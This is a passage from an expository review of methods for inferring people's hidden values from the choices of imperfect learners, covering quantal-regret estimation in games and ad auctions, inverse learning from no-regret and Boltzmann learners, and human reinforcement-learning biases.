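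A real mistake can look like a good choice if we infer a plausible but wrong value. Hartline describes a similar problem for regulators who want to check whether a seller's pricing software is competing properly. If they don't know the seller's costs, they have to infer them from the prices. In one simulation, learning programs settled on prices that were too high, but these prices would have been competitive if the sellers' costs had been higher. The check could therefore pass programs that should fail.

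### Quantal regret

Minimum regret uses only the lowest point on the regret curve, the graph of how much regret each candidate value implies. In *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (Nisan and Noti, 2018), the researchers use the whole curve. They assume that people are more likely to behave in ways that give them less regret, but don't minimise it perfectly. Their estimate is a weighted average of all the candidate values:

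v̂ = Σ v × exp(−λ × regret(v)) / Σ exp(−λ × regret(v))

Here regret(v) is the average regret the person would have if v were their true value, and both sums cover all the candidates. At λ = 0 the estimate is the average of the candidates, and as λ grows it approaches the minimum-regret estimate. As a rule of thumb, 1/λ should be the smallest difference in payoff that players would care about, perhaps 3% of a typical payoff.

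Their example uses a simple game from an earlier experiment by Selten and Chmura. One player chooses Up or Down and the other chooses Left or Right. The table shows what the first player earns, with one payoff hidden, and how often each outcome occurred over 200 rounds.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | x (7% of rounds) | 0 (4%) |
| Down | 9 (61%) | 10 (28%) |

The equilibrium method assumes that the first player is indifferent between Up and Down, since otherwise they would always choose the better one. The second player chose Left 68% of the time, so Up earns 0.68x on average and Down earns 0.68 × 9 + 0.32 × 10 = 9.32. These are equal when x is 13.7.

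For the regret methods, the first player's actual average earnings were 0.07x + 8.29. If x is 13, they earned 9.20 and could have earned 9.32 by always choosing Down, so their regret is 0.12. If x is 14, they earned 9.27 and could have earned 9.52 by always choosing Up, so their regret is 0.25. Among whole-number values of x, 13 gives the least regret.

The true payoff was 10. At that value the player's regret is 0.33, which is not much more than at 13. On the other side of the minimum, regret climbs about nine times as steeply:

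| Candidate for x | Regret | Weight at λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 13 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| 14 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 15 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 16 | 1.47 | 0.01 |

The weighted average is about 10.2. This player chose Up only 11% of the time, so they would have lost a lot if Up were worth much more than they seemed to think, but little if it were worth less. Quantal regret therefore gives more weight to the lower values.

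The formula also has a Bayesian interpretation. Suppose the probability of a whole history of choices is proportional to exp(−λ × regret), like the Boltzmann formula but applied to a history instead of a single action. If all candidates are equally likely at first, the quantal regret estimate is the posterior mean, provided that the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one is the same for every candidate. Nisan and Noti assume this for lack of better information and say that it isn't a realistic model in itself. The constant generally differs between candidates, because when more is at stake, more of the possible histories involve high regret.

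### Results in games and auctions

Nisan and Noti tested quantal regret on the auction sessions and on Selten and Chmura's full set of 12 games, played in 108 sessions with four people in each role. They hid one payoff at a time and estimated it from the other seven and the frequency of each outcome. The auction estimates use all 1,500 auctions. In the table, errors are in points for the games and coins for the auctions, and the hit rate is the share of estimates within 3 points or 6 coins of the truth.

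| Data and method | Root-mean-square error | Average error | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games: equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 68.9% |
| Games: minimum regret | 3.25 | 2.84 | 75.0% |
| Games: quantal regret | 2.29 | 2.04 | 81.6% |
| VCG: average bid | 6.46 | 5.38 | 61.7% |
| VCG: minimum regret | 6.26 | 5.13 | 63.3% |
| VCG: quantal regret | 4.22 | 3.42 | 81.7% |
| GSP: equilibrium with VCG prices | 9.73 | 7.74 | 48.3% |
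| GSP: best response | 9.87 | 8.02 | 41.7% |
| GSP: minimum regret | 8.02 | 6.32 | 56.7% |
| GSP: quantal regret | 5.09 | 3.85 | 81.7% |

Quantal regret had significantly smaller errors than every other method on each dataset. In the GSP auctions, its root-mean-square error was more than a third lower than that of minimum regret.

The minimum-regret results here are based on regret measured in coins. When Nisan and Noti measured it as Nekipelov and colleagues had, as a share of the best achievable profit, the error rose from 8.02 to 11.06 in GSP and from 6.26 to 7.15 in VCG. This supports the suspicion that the Bing estimates were inaccurate.

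### How much the range of candidates helps

A weighted average can look accurate just because the candidates are close to the truth. Across the 12 games, the payoffs ranged from 0 to 22, as did the candidates. In the example game, ignoring the players' choices and guessing the middle of that range, 11, would have come closer to the true payoff of 10 than either 13 or 13.7.

In the auctions, the candidate values were the whole numbers from 1 to 60, which average 30.5. Guessing 30.5 for every player gives a root-mean-square error of 8.85 and an average error of 7.7. Both errors are slightly lower than those of the two equilibrium methods in GSP, so those methods' estimates were no more useful than a guess that ignored the bids. Minimum regret did only a little better than the guess. Quantal regret did much better, with an error of 5.09, so the range of candidates alone can't explain its success.

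Quantal regret does not work by pulling every estimate towards the middle either. For the GSP players who valued a click at 21, it reduced the error from 10.06 to 4.72, while a guess of 30.5 would have been off by 9.5. For those with a value of 45, it reduced the error from 6.62 to 2.72, while the guess would have been off by 14.5. The shape of the regret curve explains both improvements. When a player's value is low, regret rises gently below the minimum and steeply above it, so averaging lowers the estimate. When the value is high, the slopes are reversed, so averaging raises the estimate.

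The limits of the range still affect the estimate, because they determine how far the average can move along the less steep side of the curve. In the example game, starting the range at 5 instead of 0 raises the estimate from 10.2 to 10.9. In the auctions, allowing values far above 60 would probably have made the estimates for high-value players too high, unless the observer also raised λ.

Nisan and Noti tried wider ranges of candidates in the games and still got good results, although the best λ increased with the range. Spacing the candidates more finely hardly changed the estimates. Quantal regret also beat the other methods for widely varying λ, and when they estimated payoffs separately for each person. For the auctions, they varied λ, the error measure and the part of the session they used, but not the range of candidates. When they used only the second half of the GSP sessions, the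 root-mean-square error was 4.46 for quantal regret and 6.60 for minimum regret.

Minimum regret was better in one case. In half of the games, the two players' payoffs always added up to the same total. When the researchers used this to combine evidence from both players, minimum regret had an error of 1.66 and quantal regret 1.94. Averaging over candidates is most useful when the behaviour leaves many of them plausible. With stronger evidence, it can pull a good estimate away from the truth.

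### Comparison with behavioural models

Outperforming a model of perfectly rational players is a fairly easy test, since people often don't play that way. *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics* (Noti, 2021) compared quantal regret with four models that economists designed to describe real players. Each model describes a stable pattern of play, from which Noti inferred the hidden payoff.

- In quantal-response equilibrium, players choose by the Boltzmann formula and allow for each other's mistakes.
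- In action-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls a sample of the opponent's past actions, here 12, and chooses the best response to them.
- In payoff-sampling equilibrium, a player recalls a sample of results from each of their own actions, here six, and chooses the action with the highest total.
- In impulse-balance equilibrium, a player feels drawn to the other action whenever it would have paid more, with losses counting double. Play settles where the pulls in each direction are equal.

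Noti used the same 108 sessions of games and the same range of 0 to 22.

| Method | Root-mean-square error | Average error | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81.1% |
| Action-sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85.4% |
| Payoff-sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85.0% |
| Impulse-balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82.1% |
| Quantal-response | 2.82 | 2.25 | 82.5% |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 68.9% |

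All four behavioural models had better hit rates than quantal regret but larger root-mean-square errors. They were often very close to the truth but occasionally far from it, while quantal regret rarely made large errors. Its advantage in root-mean-square error was statistically significant only against impulse-balance equilibrium. Action-sampling equilibrium was about as good as quantal regret overall, and its average error was slightly smaller.

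The comparison favoured some of the behavioural models, because their settings, such as the sample of 12 actions, were the ones that best fitted these same games when the payoffs were known. Noti chose λ for quantal regret by the rule of thumb, and setting it from the other 11 games didn't change the result. Widening the range to 40 made every method less accurate, especially impulse-balance equilibrium, which became worse than Nash equilibrium.

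Noti also points out that quantal regret works the same way for games and auctions, while an equilibrium model needs a new analysis for each setting. An observer who cares most about avoiding large errors would have reason to prefer quantal regret. If being close most of the time matters more, action-sampling looks better, at least in simple games like these.

None of the six methods uses the order of play in these games, so they can't distinguish someone who learned to prefer Down from someone who learned to prefer Up if both played each action equally often overall. The regret methods don't specify a learning rule, which avoids the risk of specifying a wrong one but also discards information that changes in behaviour could provide. Biased updating can still mislead them, just as it can mislead the methods that assume improvement.

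### From coins to other values

When researchers assign the values themselves, they know the right answer and can score each estimate, which solves the problem that Chan, Critch and Dragan described. The experiments show that an observer can often recover a single hidden number from the behaviour of people who are still adjusting their choices. But the observer started with a lot of information: how payoffs depended on the hidden number and, in the games, the other seven payoffs.

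The auction sessions where players had to discover their own values are closer to someone learning what they like. Under GSP, the error of quantal regret was 3.71 coins when players knew their values and 6.17 when they didn't. For minimum regret, the errors were 5.72 and 9.80. Under VCG, the differences were small and not statistically significant. The inference can therefore be much less accurate when players don't know their own values, even though each value is a fixed number of coins that shows up in their earnings. A taste in films is harder to discover because it doesn't show up in earnings.

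The players may also have cared about more than the coins. If a player with a low value enjoyed winning the top position, part of their overbidding was not a mistake, and an estimate of 29 coins may partly reflect something they wanted. The experiment can't distinguish this enjoyment from an error of judgement, because the researchers defined the true value as the number of coins they had assigned.

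Data from Bing suggest that advertisers care about more than clicks. In *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, Noti and Syrgkanis (2020) studied thousands of advertisers over two weeks. They estimated each advertiser's value per click by quantal regret, which gave steadier results from day to day than minimum regret. They then fitted a learning rule that moves the bid in whichever direction would have earned more in the previous hour.

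Noti and Syrgkanis had no true values to compare against, so they tested how well the learning model predicted later bids. When they trained it on night-time bids and tested it on days with higher bids, its average error was 16.5%, compared with 19.1% for the best forecasting method that used only past bids and 19.7% for a model that always chose the best response to the previous hour. When conditions stayed the same, the best forecasting method had an error of 10.4% and the learning model 12.0%. Estimating what people want thus seems most useful for predicting what they will do in new circumstances.

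Noti and Syrgkanis then added a term for how visible an advertiser wanted to be, separate from the value of clicks. In the test where conditions stayed the same, this reduced the median error from 9.3% to 7.8% and improved the predictions for 68% of advertisers. Because the model hadn't seen these bids, the improvement is reasonable evidence that the value per click left out something advertisers cared about, though a more flexible model may fit better for other reasons. A method that allows for only one kind of value has to treat anything else a person cares about as more of that value or as a mistake.

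Regret methods also rely on prices. An advertiser pays for clicks, so their bids show how they weigh clicks against money. A viewer who pays a flat monthly fee doesn't trade money for individual films. Without prices, a constant reward fits any behaviour with zero regret, so the minimum-regret estimate would be that the viewer has no preferences. Assuming that true regret is small doesn't solve the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a learner with small regret may reveal only which option is best.

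When there are no prices from which to infer people's values, an observer can create them by offering payments. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), the observer changes what players earn from each action, round by round, and infers their values from how they respond. The method assumes only that the players are no-regret learners.

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) shows that even payments can't reveal everything about players' values under common no-regret learning rules. Players following these rules respond only to differences in payoff between their own actions. In the example game, adding 5 to the first player's earnings whenever the second player chooses Left would not change how the first player chooses between Up and Down. The researchers could recover x only because they already knew that Down and Left paid 9. Similarly, someone may care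 a great deal about what other people do, but their choices won't show it if they can't influence what those people do.

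## What a learner's behaviour can and cannot reveal

An observer could use prices to infer what a click was worth to a bidder. Without prices, the observer has only the learner's choices, and what it can infer from them depends on what it assumes about the learner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues worked out how much of a person's reward function an observer can recover under each of two assumptions. Their results are mathematical, and they ran no experiments.

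### Two kinds of learner and three tests

The first kind is the no-regret learner. Their total regret after T choices might be at most √T, for example.

The second kind of learner chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using current estimates of the rewards. These estimates must approach the truth, in the sense that the learner's largest error about any option at each step, summed over all T steps, grows more slowly than T. This is demanding because a viewer, for example, has to end up with an accurate opinion of the genres they dislike as well as the ones they love.

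The observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and guesses a reward function at every step. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure its error in three ways:

- **Best action:** how much someone would lose by always taking the option that the observer rates highest.
- **Choice probabilities:** how far the Boltzmann choices implied by the guess are from those implied by the true reward, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.
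- **Full reward:** the observer's largest error about the reward of any option.

The observer passes a test if its total error grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that its average error goes to zero. If it needs only one final guess, it can pick one of its earlier guesses at random, and the expected error of that guess is the average error over all the steps.

| Test | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner whose estimates converge |
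|---|---|---|
| Best action | Possible | Conjectured |
| Choice probabilities | Impossible | Conjectured |
| Full reward | Impossible | Possible |

The table is the same whether the person repeats a single choice or moves between states, except that with several states the observer estimates Q-values instead of rewards.

### Why small regret may reveal only the best option

Suppose a viewer watches a thriller every evening. They might value thrillers, documentaries and comedies at 1/3 each, or thrillers at 1 and the other two at 0. The viewer has no regret in either case, since no other genre would have been better.

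The observer sees the same evenings in both cases, so it makes the same guesses. The value of a thriller differs by 2/3 between the cases, so the observer's errors in the two cases add up to at least 2/3 each evening. Over T evenings, its total error in one of the cases is therefore at least T/3, or 1/3 per evening on average, however large T is. The observer fails the test of choice probabilities for the same reason. At β = 1, the first reward implies choosing thrillers a third of the time and the second implies 58%, and no single guess can match both.

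Even a learner who has to explore, unlike this viewer, who happened to start with the right genre, may reveal little about their values. Guo and colleagues describe a learner who chooses at random for about T^(2/3) of T rounds and then commits to whichever option has the best average. Over 1,000 evenings, that means about 100 random evenings followed by 900 of the same genre. This learner's average regret goes to zero whatever the rewards are. But the random choices don't depend on the rewards, so the observer learns only which genre had the best average.

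### Copying the last choice

An observer can still find the best action, by guessing on each evening that the best genre is the one the viewer chose the evening before. Its losses are then the viewer's own losses, one evening late. The first guess is arbitrary and can cost at most 1 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the viewer's total regret is at most f(T), the observer's total loss is at most

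1 + f(T)

This method requires no knowledge of how the viewer learns, but it never chooses better than the viewer does. If thrillers disappeared from the catalogue, an observer that knew only that thrillers were the best genre would not know what to suggest instead.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend the method to several states by copying the learner's last action in each one, and give a limit of f(T) plus the number of states. That limit looks too low when people can't undo a mistake. Suppose the viewer must first choose between two film services with year-long contracts, only one of which has anything they like, and happens to choose the right one. An observer that must guess beforehand will be wrong half the time, and anyone who followed its wrong guess would lose out every evening of the year, not just the first.

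### Averaging a Boltzmann learner's choices

A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never stops choosing the inferior options entirely, so how often they choose each one says something about how much worse it is. The observer calculates each option's share of all the choices so far, pₜ(a), and finds the reward that would produce those shares:

Rₜ(a) = (1/β) × [ln pₜ(a) − average of ln pₜ over all options] + average reward

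The observer has to know β, and also the average reward across the options, because adding a constant to every reward would not change the choices. Suppose β is 1, the average reward is 3, and in 100 evenings a viewer has watched 66 thrillers, 25 documentaries and 9 comedies. The formula gives rewards of 3.99, 3.02 and 2.00, close to the viewer's rewards of 4, 3 and 2 in earlier examples.

There are two sources of error. The observed shares differ by chance from the learner's average choice probabilities, and those averages include choices based on the learner's earlier, less accurate estimates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a limit with one term for each. With k options, and with probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error at step t is at most

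(2/βκ) × √[2 ln(2k(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)] + (1/κ) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

Here f is an upper bound on the learner's total error, and κ is the smallest share of any option, either in the choices so far or in the choices the learner would make with perfect estimates. If f(t) is √t, both terms shrink roughly as 1/√t, and the total error over T steps grows roughly as √T.

The factor 1/κ can be very large. With rewards of 4, 3 and 2, a viewer at β = 1 eventually chooses comedies 9% of the time, so 1/κ is at least 11. At β = 3, the share of comedies falls to 0.24% and 1/κ rises to about 420. A viewer who makes fewer slips is much harder to learn about because the observer hardly ever sees them choose what they like least.

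Even in the easier case, the guarantee is weak over a human lifetime. At β = 1, with ε = 0.05, the first term alone is 3.4 after 1,000 evenings, although the rewards differ by only 2. That term would fall below 0.5 only after more than 60,000 evenings. This is a worst-case limit, and the chance error would usually be far smaller, around 0.1 for comedies after 1,000 evenings. The limit also counts errors only after the learner has tried every option, which may never happen in a catalogue of thousands of films.

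The result partly settles the two conjectures in the table. If the observer's estimate of every option is within 0.1 of its true value, the option it rates highest is at most 0.2 worse than the best option, and its predicted choice probabilities must also be close to the true ones. So for a single repeated choice, the observer passes all three tests once the learner has tried every option. The conjectured limits would be stronger because they don't contain 1/κ.

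With several states, the observer applies the same formula to each state separately, and its errors are weighted less in states the learner seldom visits. But choices within a state reveal only differences between Q-values, so the observer must take the average Q-value in each state as given. Reward shaping changes exactly those averages, so this method doesn't resolve the ambiguity that shaping creates.

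### When early mistakes fade

The averaging strategy pools all the choices and treats them as if a Boltzmann-rational expert had made them. It ignores the order of the choices, as the Bayesian method for experts does. For a learner, it relies on accurate choices eventually outnumbering the early, inaccurate ones.

Suppose a viewer has thrillers and comedies the wrong way round for their first 100 evenings, valuing comedies at 4 and thrillers at 2, and then has the right estimates from the next evening on. With β = 1 and leaving chance aside, the observer would infer the following:

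| Evenings so far | Inferred advantage of thrillers over comedies | True advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.0 | 2 |
| 200 | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 1.9 | 2 |

The viewer has been choosing correctly for 900 evenings before the observer infers even 70% of the difference. Using only recent choices would reduce this error but leave fewer choices to average.

The error persists if the viewer never corrects the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their Boltzmann model leaves out people's limited ability to form accurate estimates. They also assume that each option gives the same reward every time, and leave open whether the results hold when rewards vary.

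The observer must not interfere either. If the service decides what plays, the shares partly reflect its decisions, and it can lock in the viewer's early mistakes.

### How long someone persists with an inferior option

An observer who knows the learner's exploration rule can infer much more from the learner's behaviour. Guo and colleagues show that the observer can then infer how much worse an inferior option is from the number of times the learner tries it before giving up on it.

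Take a listener who expects to play T songs in all. They play one song from each genre in turn, score each song between 0 and 1, and keep an average for each genre. After n songs from each, they drop any genre whose average is below the best one by at least

2√(2 ln T / n)

This margin shrinks as evidence builds up. The listener drops a genre when its shortfall first exceeds the margin, so the margin at that moment is a good estimate of the gap.

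Suppose T is 10,000 and the listener drops jazz after 295 songs. The gap is then about 2√(18.42/295), or 0.50. If they drop folk after 1,180 songs, four times as many, the gap is half as large, 0.25. An observer that knows the favourite genre averages 0.8 can estimate that jazz averages 0.30 and folk 0.55, without seeing any scores.

Guo and colleagues derived a similar estimate for a listener who never permanently drops a genre. This listener adds a bonus of √(2 ln T / n) to each genre's average, where n is now the number of songs they have played from that genre, and always picks the genre with the highest total. When they switch from jazz back to their favourite for the last time, the two totals are about equal, so the gap in enjoyment is about the difference between the bonuses. If they have played 60 jazz songs and 2,000 from the favourite genre by then, the bonuses are about 0.55 and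 0.10, and their unrounded values give a gap of about 0.46.

Both estimates rely on knowing how cautious the listener is. If the real margin were half as wide, the same 295 songs would imply a gap of 0.25. An observer that knows the type of rule but not its scale can still infer ratios, for example that jazz falls short by twice as much as folk.

Guo and colleagues proved that if a learner tries an option n times on average, any observer's average error is at least 1/(16√n) for some rewards. Over T choices, efficient learners try inferior options a number of times roughly proportional to ln T, so n grows extremely slowly for those options. A listener would have to go from 10,000 songs to 10¹⁶ to halve this limit, because that is what it takes to quadruple ln T. A learner who explores more is easier to learn about but earns less reward. Very bad options are the hardest for an observer to value,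 because the learner abandons them soonest.

In the auctions, less regret helped the observer because, as Hartline notes, it leaves fewer values consistent with the bids. The difference is that an auction observer can calculate what every other bid would have won and cost, while Guo and colleagues' observer learns about an option only through the learner's attempts to find out about it.

Guo and colleagues tested their method on simulated bandits and on data about battery charging methods. In the battery test, a program searched for the charging method with the longest battery life, and the observer estimated the lifetimes from the order of the program's experiments. The estimates improved as the search went on, even with 20 charging methods. This shows that the formulas work when a program follows the assumed rule. People often randomise their choices, and Guo and colleagues leave that case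 to later work.

### Recovering beliefs instead of values

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) studies learners who randomise their choices. The observer doesn't need to know the exact learning algorithm, but it tries to recover only the learner's current beliefs about the options, not what the options are really worth.

In their main model, the probability of choosing an option depends on its estimated value μ and on how unsure the learner is about it, σ:

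P(a) = v((μₐ − c)/σₐ)

Here v is a fixed curve that rises from 0 to 1, and c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. The observer can calculate σ from how often the learner has tried each option, if it knows how uncertain they were at the start and how much the rewards vary. It can then work backwards from the choice probabilities to the believed gap between options a and b:

μₐ − μ_b = σₐv⁻¹(P(a)) − σ_b v⁻¹(P(b))

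Suppose a listener has played 100 rock songs and 25 jazz songs and now chooses jazz 30% of the time. If v is the cumulative normal curve and both the initial uncertainty and the variation in rewards have variance 1, the listener believes that rock is better by 0.155. At 31%, the gap would be 0.147, so a small error in the share barely changes the estimate. But at 1% the gap is 0.69, and at 0.1% it is 0.91. Here a change of less than one percentage point alters the estimate substantially, and an observer would need thousands of choices to detect it. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the learner is still choosing between options fairly often.

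The observer also has to estimate the learner's choice probabilities, which a single choice doesn't reveal. In one set of simulations, the learner kept the same probabilities for batches of 500 to 2,000 choices before learning anything new. A person is likely to change their mind much sooner. In another set, the observer received the exact probabilities, and its errors stayed limited even when the learner's rule differed somewhat from the one the observer assumed.

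If a viewer gave up on thrillers after one bad film, this method would correctly infer their low opinion of the genre, but it would not reveal that the opinion is wrong.

### Letting costs change

A learner who always picks the same option may have to reconsider if that option becomes more expensive. *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (Alaei, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2019) used this to predict how advertisers would respond to changes in Google's auctions. In its model, each option has a fixed average value, which the agent discovers by trying it, and a cost that changes from round to round. The agent and the observer both see the costs before the agent chooses, but only the agent sees the rewards. The observer assumes that the agent's total regret stays within a known limit.

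Suppose a viewer rents a thriller on 20 evenings when it costs 0.3 more than a documentary, and a documentary on 20 evenings when the thriller costs 0.5 more. If their total regret is at most 1, their average regret over either set of 20 evenings is at most 0.05. A thriller must therefore be worth between 0.25 and 0.55 more to them than a documentary. If the two prices had always been equal, the viewer could have chosen thrillers every time, and we could infer only that they did not value thrillers much less than documentaries.

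The observer keeps every set of values that would be consistent with the agent's choices and the limit on regret. Each round, it predicts the option that is best under the largest share of those values. Alaei and colleagues proved that if the agent's regret is at most f(T), the regret of the predictions is at most of order

k⁴ × (f(T) + 1) × ln T

With ten options and an agent who has no regret, k⁴ ln T is larger than T until T passes 100,000, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest. Some error is unavoidable. If two options the agent has never tried become affordable in each round, the observer can only guess between them, and the total loss can reach k/4.

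Alaei and colleagues judge the observer by the regret of its predictions rather than by how well it recovers the agent's values, because some values make no difference to what the agent does. If an option always costs too much to be worth choosing, its exact value affects neither the agent's behaviour nor the prediction.

### Paying the learner

An observer who can pay the learner can infer the learner's values without waiting for costs to change. The method in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* recovers how much better or worse each option is for any no-regret learner, even one who doesn't know their own values at first.

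An observer cannot infer a learner's values by raising the payment for an inferior option until the learner switches to it, because a no-regret learner may respond to the whole history of payments instead of the latest one. A learner who has so far done better than any fixed choice can also ignore new offers for a long time before their regret becomes positive.

The method instead adjusts the payments continually:

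1. Offer a payment of 1 for every option.
2. Observe which option the learner chooses.
3. Reduce the payment for that option slightly and raise the others, keeping the total the same and every payment between 0 and 2.
4. After many rounds, average the payments offered for each option. The lower an option's average payment, the more the learner values it.

The payments gradually make the options equally attractive. Suppose a thriller is worth 0.8 to a viewer, a documentary 0.5 and a comedy 0.2. The average payments approach 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3, so that each film plus its payment is worth 1.5. The payments then differ by the same amounts as the values, but in the opposite direction. A viewer can no longer hide their other preferences by always choosing thrillers, because the payment for thrillers would fall until that choice caused regret.

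If the learner's regret over T rounds is at most C√T, an observer can estimate the values of m options to within ε in at most order (m³ + C²m²)/ε² rounds. Making the estimate ten times as precise raises this bound a hundredfold. The observer pays about 1 per round on average, which in this example is more than any of the films is worth to the viewer.

The method assumes that the learner's values stay fixed and lie between 0 and 1, and that payments add to them. With several players, the observer also needs to send private signals. While it learns about one player, it tells each of the others which action to take and pays them well to comply. Every player must have small regret for each signal separately. Otherwise, credit built up earlier could let a player respond late and still have small regret overall.

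### Learning from responses to recommendations

Recommendations can sometimes replace payments, but the best results so far are for people who already know what they want. *Learning to Recommend in Unknown Games* (Alanqary, Baba and colleagues, 2026) studies a moderator who recommends actions to several people whose outcomes depend on one another's choices. Each person knows their own values and how the moderator chooses recommendations, so they can infer something from a recommendation about what the others are likely to do.

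Suppose the moderator tells a driver to take the bridge. Switching to the tunnel would shorten the driver's trip by 10 minutes if another driver takes the bridge, but add 5 minutes if the other driver takes the tunnel. The switch is worthwhile if the chance that the other driver is on the bridge exceeds one third. The moderator can find this threshold by varying that chance and watching when the driver starts to ignore the recommendation. It then learns that the possible saving matters twice as much to the driver as the possible loss, but not how many minutes the driver would save or lose.

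How much the moderator can learn depends on how people deviate. Under best response, each person always takes the best available action. Under the paper's version of quantal response, a person may switch to any action at least as good as the recommended one, and larger improvements are more likely. Alanqary and colleagues proved that quantal response usually reveals each person's values up to scale, apart from anything their own action can't affect. As with a Boltzmann learner, the choices that fall short of the best are informative. Best response can leave several substantively different sets of values possible, because the moderator never sees which other actions would also have been improvements.

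The result assumes that no action is at least as good as another regardless of what other people do. When a viewer chooses films alone, no one else's actions affect the choice, so one film is better than another and the moderator has no tipping point to find. The method also gives no guarantee for people who are still discovering their values, since a deviation would reflect a mistaken estimate of those values.

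When users are still learning, the system in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* recovers only the best item, while Yao and colleagues' system can recover the relative weight a user places on every feature. If the user already knew their own taste, a system could recover these weights using a number of comparisons that grows only logarithmically with the required precision. If the user learns too slowly, the system may never recover the weights, because the user's estimates may stay a fixed distance from their real taste however many items they try.

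## How people learn from reward, and what that does to inferred values

An observer who simulates a learner has to choose a learning rule, and so far these rules have mostly come from reinforcement learning textbooks. Psychologists find out which rules people follow by reversing the observer's problem. They set the reward for each choice and infer from a person's choices how that person learns.

### Fitting a learner to a person

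In a typical experiment, a person repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar symbols and learns by trial and error which one brings more reward. Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues (2017), in *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning*, gave 40 adults several such pairs. Each choice won or lost one point. In some pairs, one symbol won 75% of the time and the other 25%. In another, each symbol won half the time. In the last, one symbol won 83% of the time and the other 17%, until the odds swapped halfway through. Each person made 192 choices.

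The basic model is Q-learning with Boltzmann choices, as in Giles and Chan's method, but with no later states. The estimate Q for each symbol starts at zero and changes by α(r − Q) after a result r. Because the researchers know r, the only unknowns are the learning rate α and the choice-noise parameter β.

Suppose someone picks symbol A and wins, picks A again and loses, then switches to B. With α = 0.3 and β = 3, the model gives these three choices a joint probability of 0.20. Increasing the learning rate α to 0.8, with the same β, raises the probability to 0.40. A computer searches for the α and β that make all of a person's choices most probable.

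Palminteri and colleagues checked their fitting procedure on simulated people whose parameters they knew. The correlations between the true and recovered parameters ranged from 0.70 to 0.89, so the fits are informative, but an estimate for one person can still be inaccurate. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalises each extra parameter and gives better models lower scores.

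### Good news counts for more

Half of the participants saw only the result of the symbol they chose. On average, their estimates moved further after a result that was better than expected than after one that was worse (p = 0.03). The other half also saw what the rejected symbol would have paid. For that symbol, bad results moved their estimates further than good ones. People therefore learned most from results suggesting they had chosen well. In this second group, a model with one learning rate for confirming results and another for disconfirming ones had a BIC of 155, compared with 179 for a model with a single rate.

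This bias can distort what an observer infers. Suppose a viewer loves half of all thrillers, each worth +1, and hates the other half, each worth −1. Thrillers are then worth 0 to them on average. If good news moves their estimate three times as far as bad news, the estimate settles at around 0.5, where the two effects balance:

3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 × (1 + 0.5)

The viewer will now prefer thrillers to documentaries that are reliably worth 0.3. An observer who assumes equal learning rates has to attribute this preference to the rewards, for example by inferring that a good thriller delights the viewer more than a bad one annoys them.

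In the experiment, people with a stronger bias were more likely to settle on a favourite when two symbols had the same odds (the correlations were 0.54 and 0.46 in the two groups). An observer who saw only their choices would wrongly conclude that the favourite paid better. More biased people were also slower to change their behaviour after the odds swapped.

However, a tendency to repeat past choices could produce much of the same behaviour. Palminteri and colleagues had tested a model with a tendency to repeat the last choice, and it fitted worse than the confirmation model. Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, reanalysed the same data using a model in which the tendency builds up gradually over several choices. That model fitted best in both groups. When they allowed for both gradual repetition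 and unequal learning rates, the difference between the learning rates in the first group was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.88).

Unequal learning rates would mean that the viewer believes thrillers are better than they are, while repetition would mean that the viewer may have an accurate opinion of thrillers and keep choosing them anyway. An observer that is unsure which explanation is true should consider both. With 20 people in each group, these experiments are too small to settle how common each one is.

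### Values learned relative to the alternatives

The next departure from the textbook learner has stronger evidence. In *Reference-point centering and range-adaptation enhance human reinforcement learning*, Bavard, Lebreton and colleagues (2018) had 60 people learn about pairs of symbols. In one pair the prize was €1, and in another it was 10 cents. In two more, people tried to avoid losing €1 or 10 cents. The better symbol in each pair gave the good result 75% of the time, and the worse symbol 25%. People then chose between symbols from different pairs, without seeing the results.

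People picked the better symbol from the 10-cent pair, worth 7.5 cents on average, in 71% of the choices that included it. They picked the worse symbol from the €1 pair only 41% of the time, though it was worth 25 cents. They also favoured a symbol that lost 2.5 cents on average, but had been the better one in its pair, over one that gained 2.5 cents. Caring little about the size of a prize might also explain the 71% and 41% figures, but the preference for a losing symbol is hard to explain by how much anyone values money.

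Bavard and colleagues explained these choices with a model in which people learn from a mixture of two quantities:

learned reward = ω × relative reward + (1 − ω) × absolute reward

The relative reward depends on how a result compares with the others available in the same pair. At ω = 0 a person learns what each symbol pays, and at ω = 1 they learn only how it compares. The average fitted ω in the final test was 0.50. People with a higher ω learned the 10-cent pairs better but did worse in the final test, so learning from relative reward helps people choose within a setting but misleads them outside it.

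Bavard, Rustichini and Palminteri (2021) ran a larger study with 800 people and prizes of 10 points or 1 point. Molinaro and Collins (2023) reanalysed the data in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning* and report that people chose a symbol worth 2.5 points over one worth 0.75 42% of the time, less often than chance. According to LNC2, Palminteri's laboratory in Paris, the mistake was more pronounced when the original learning had been easier.

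The effect isn't limited to Western participants either. *Outcome context-dependence is not WEIRD* (2023) used a similar design with 561 people in several countries. WEIRD stands for the Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies where most psychology experiments take place.

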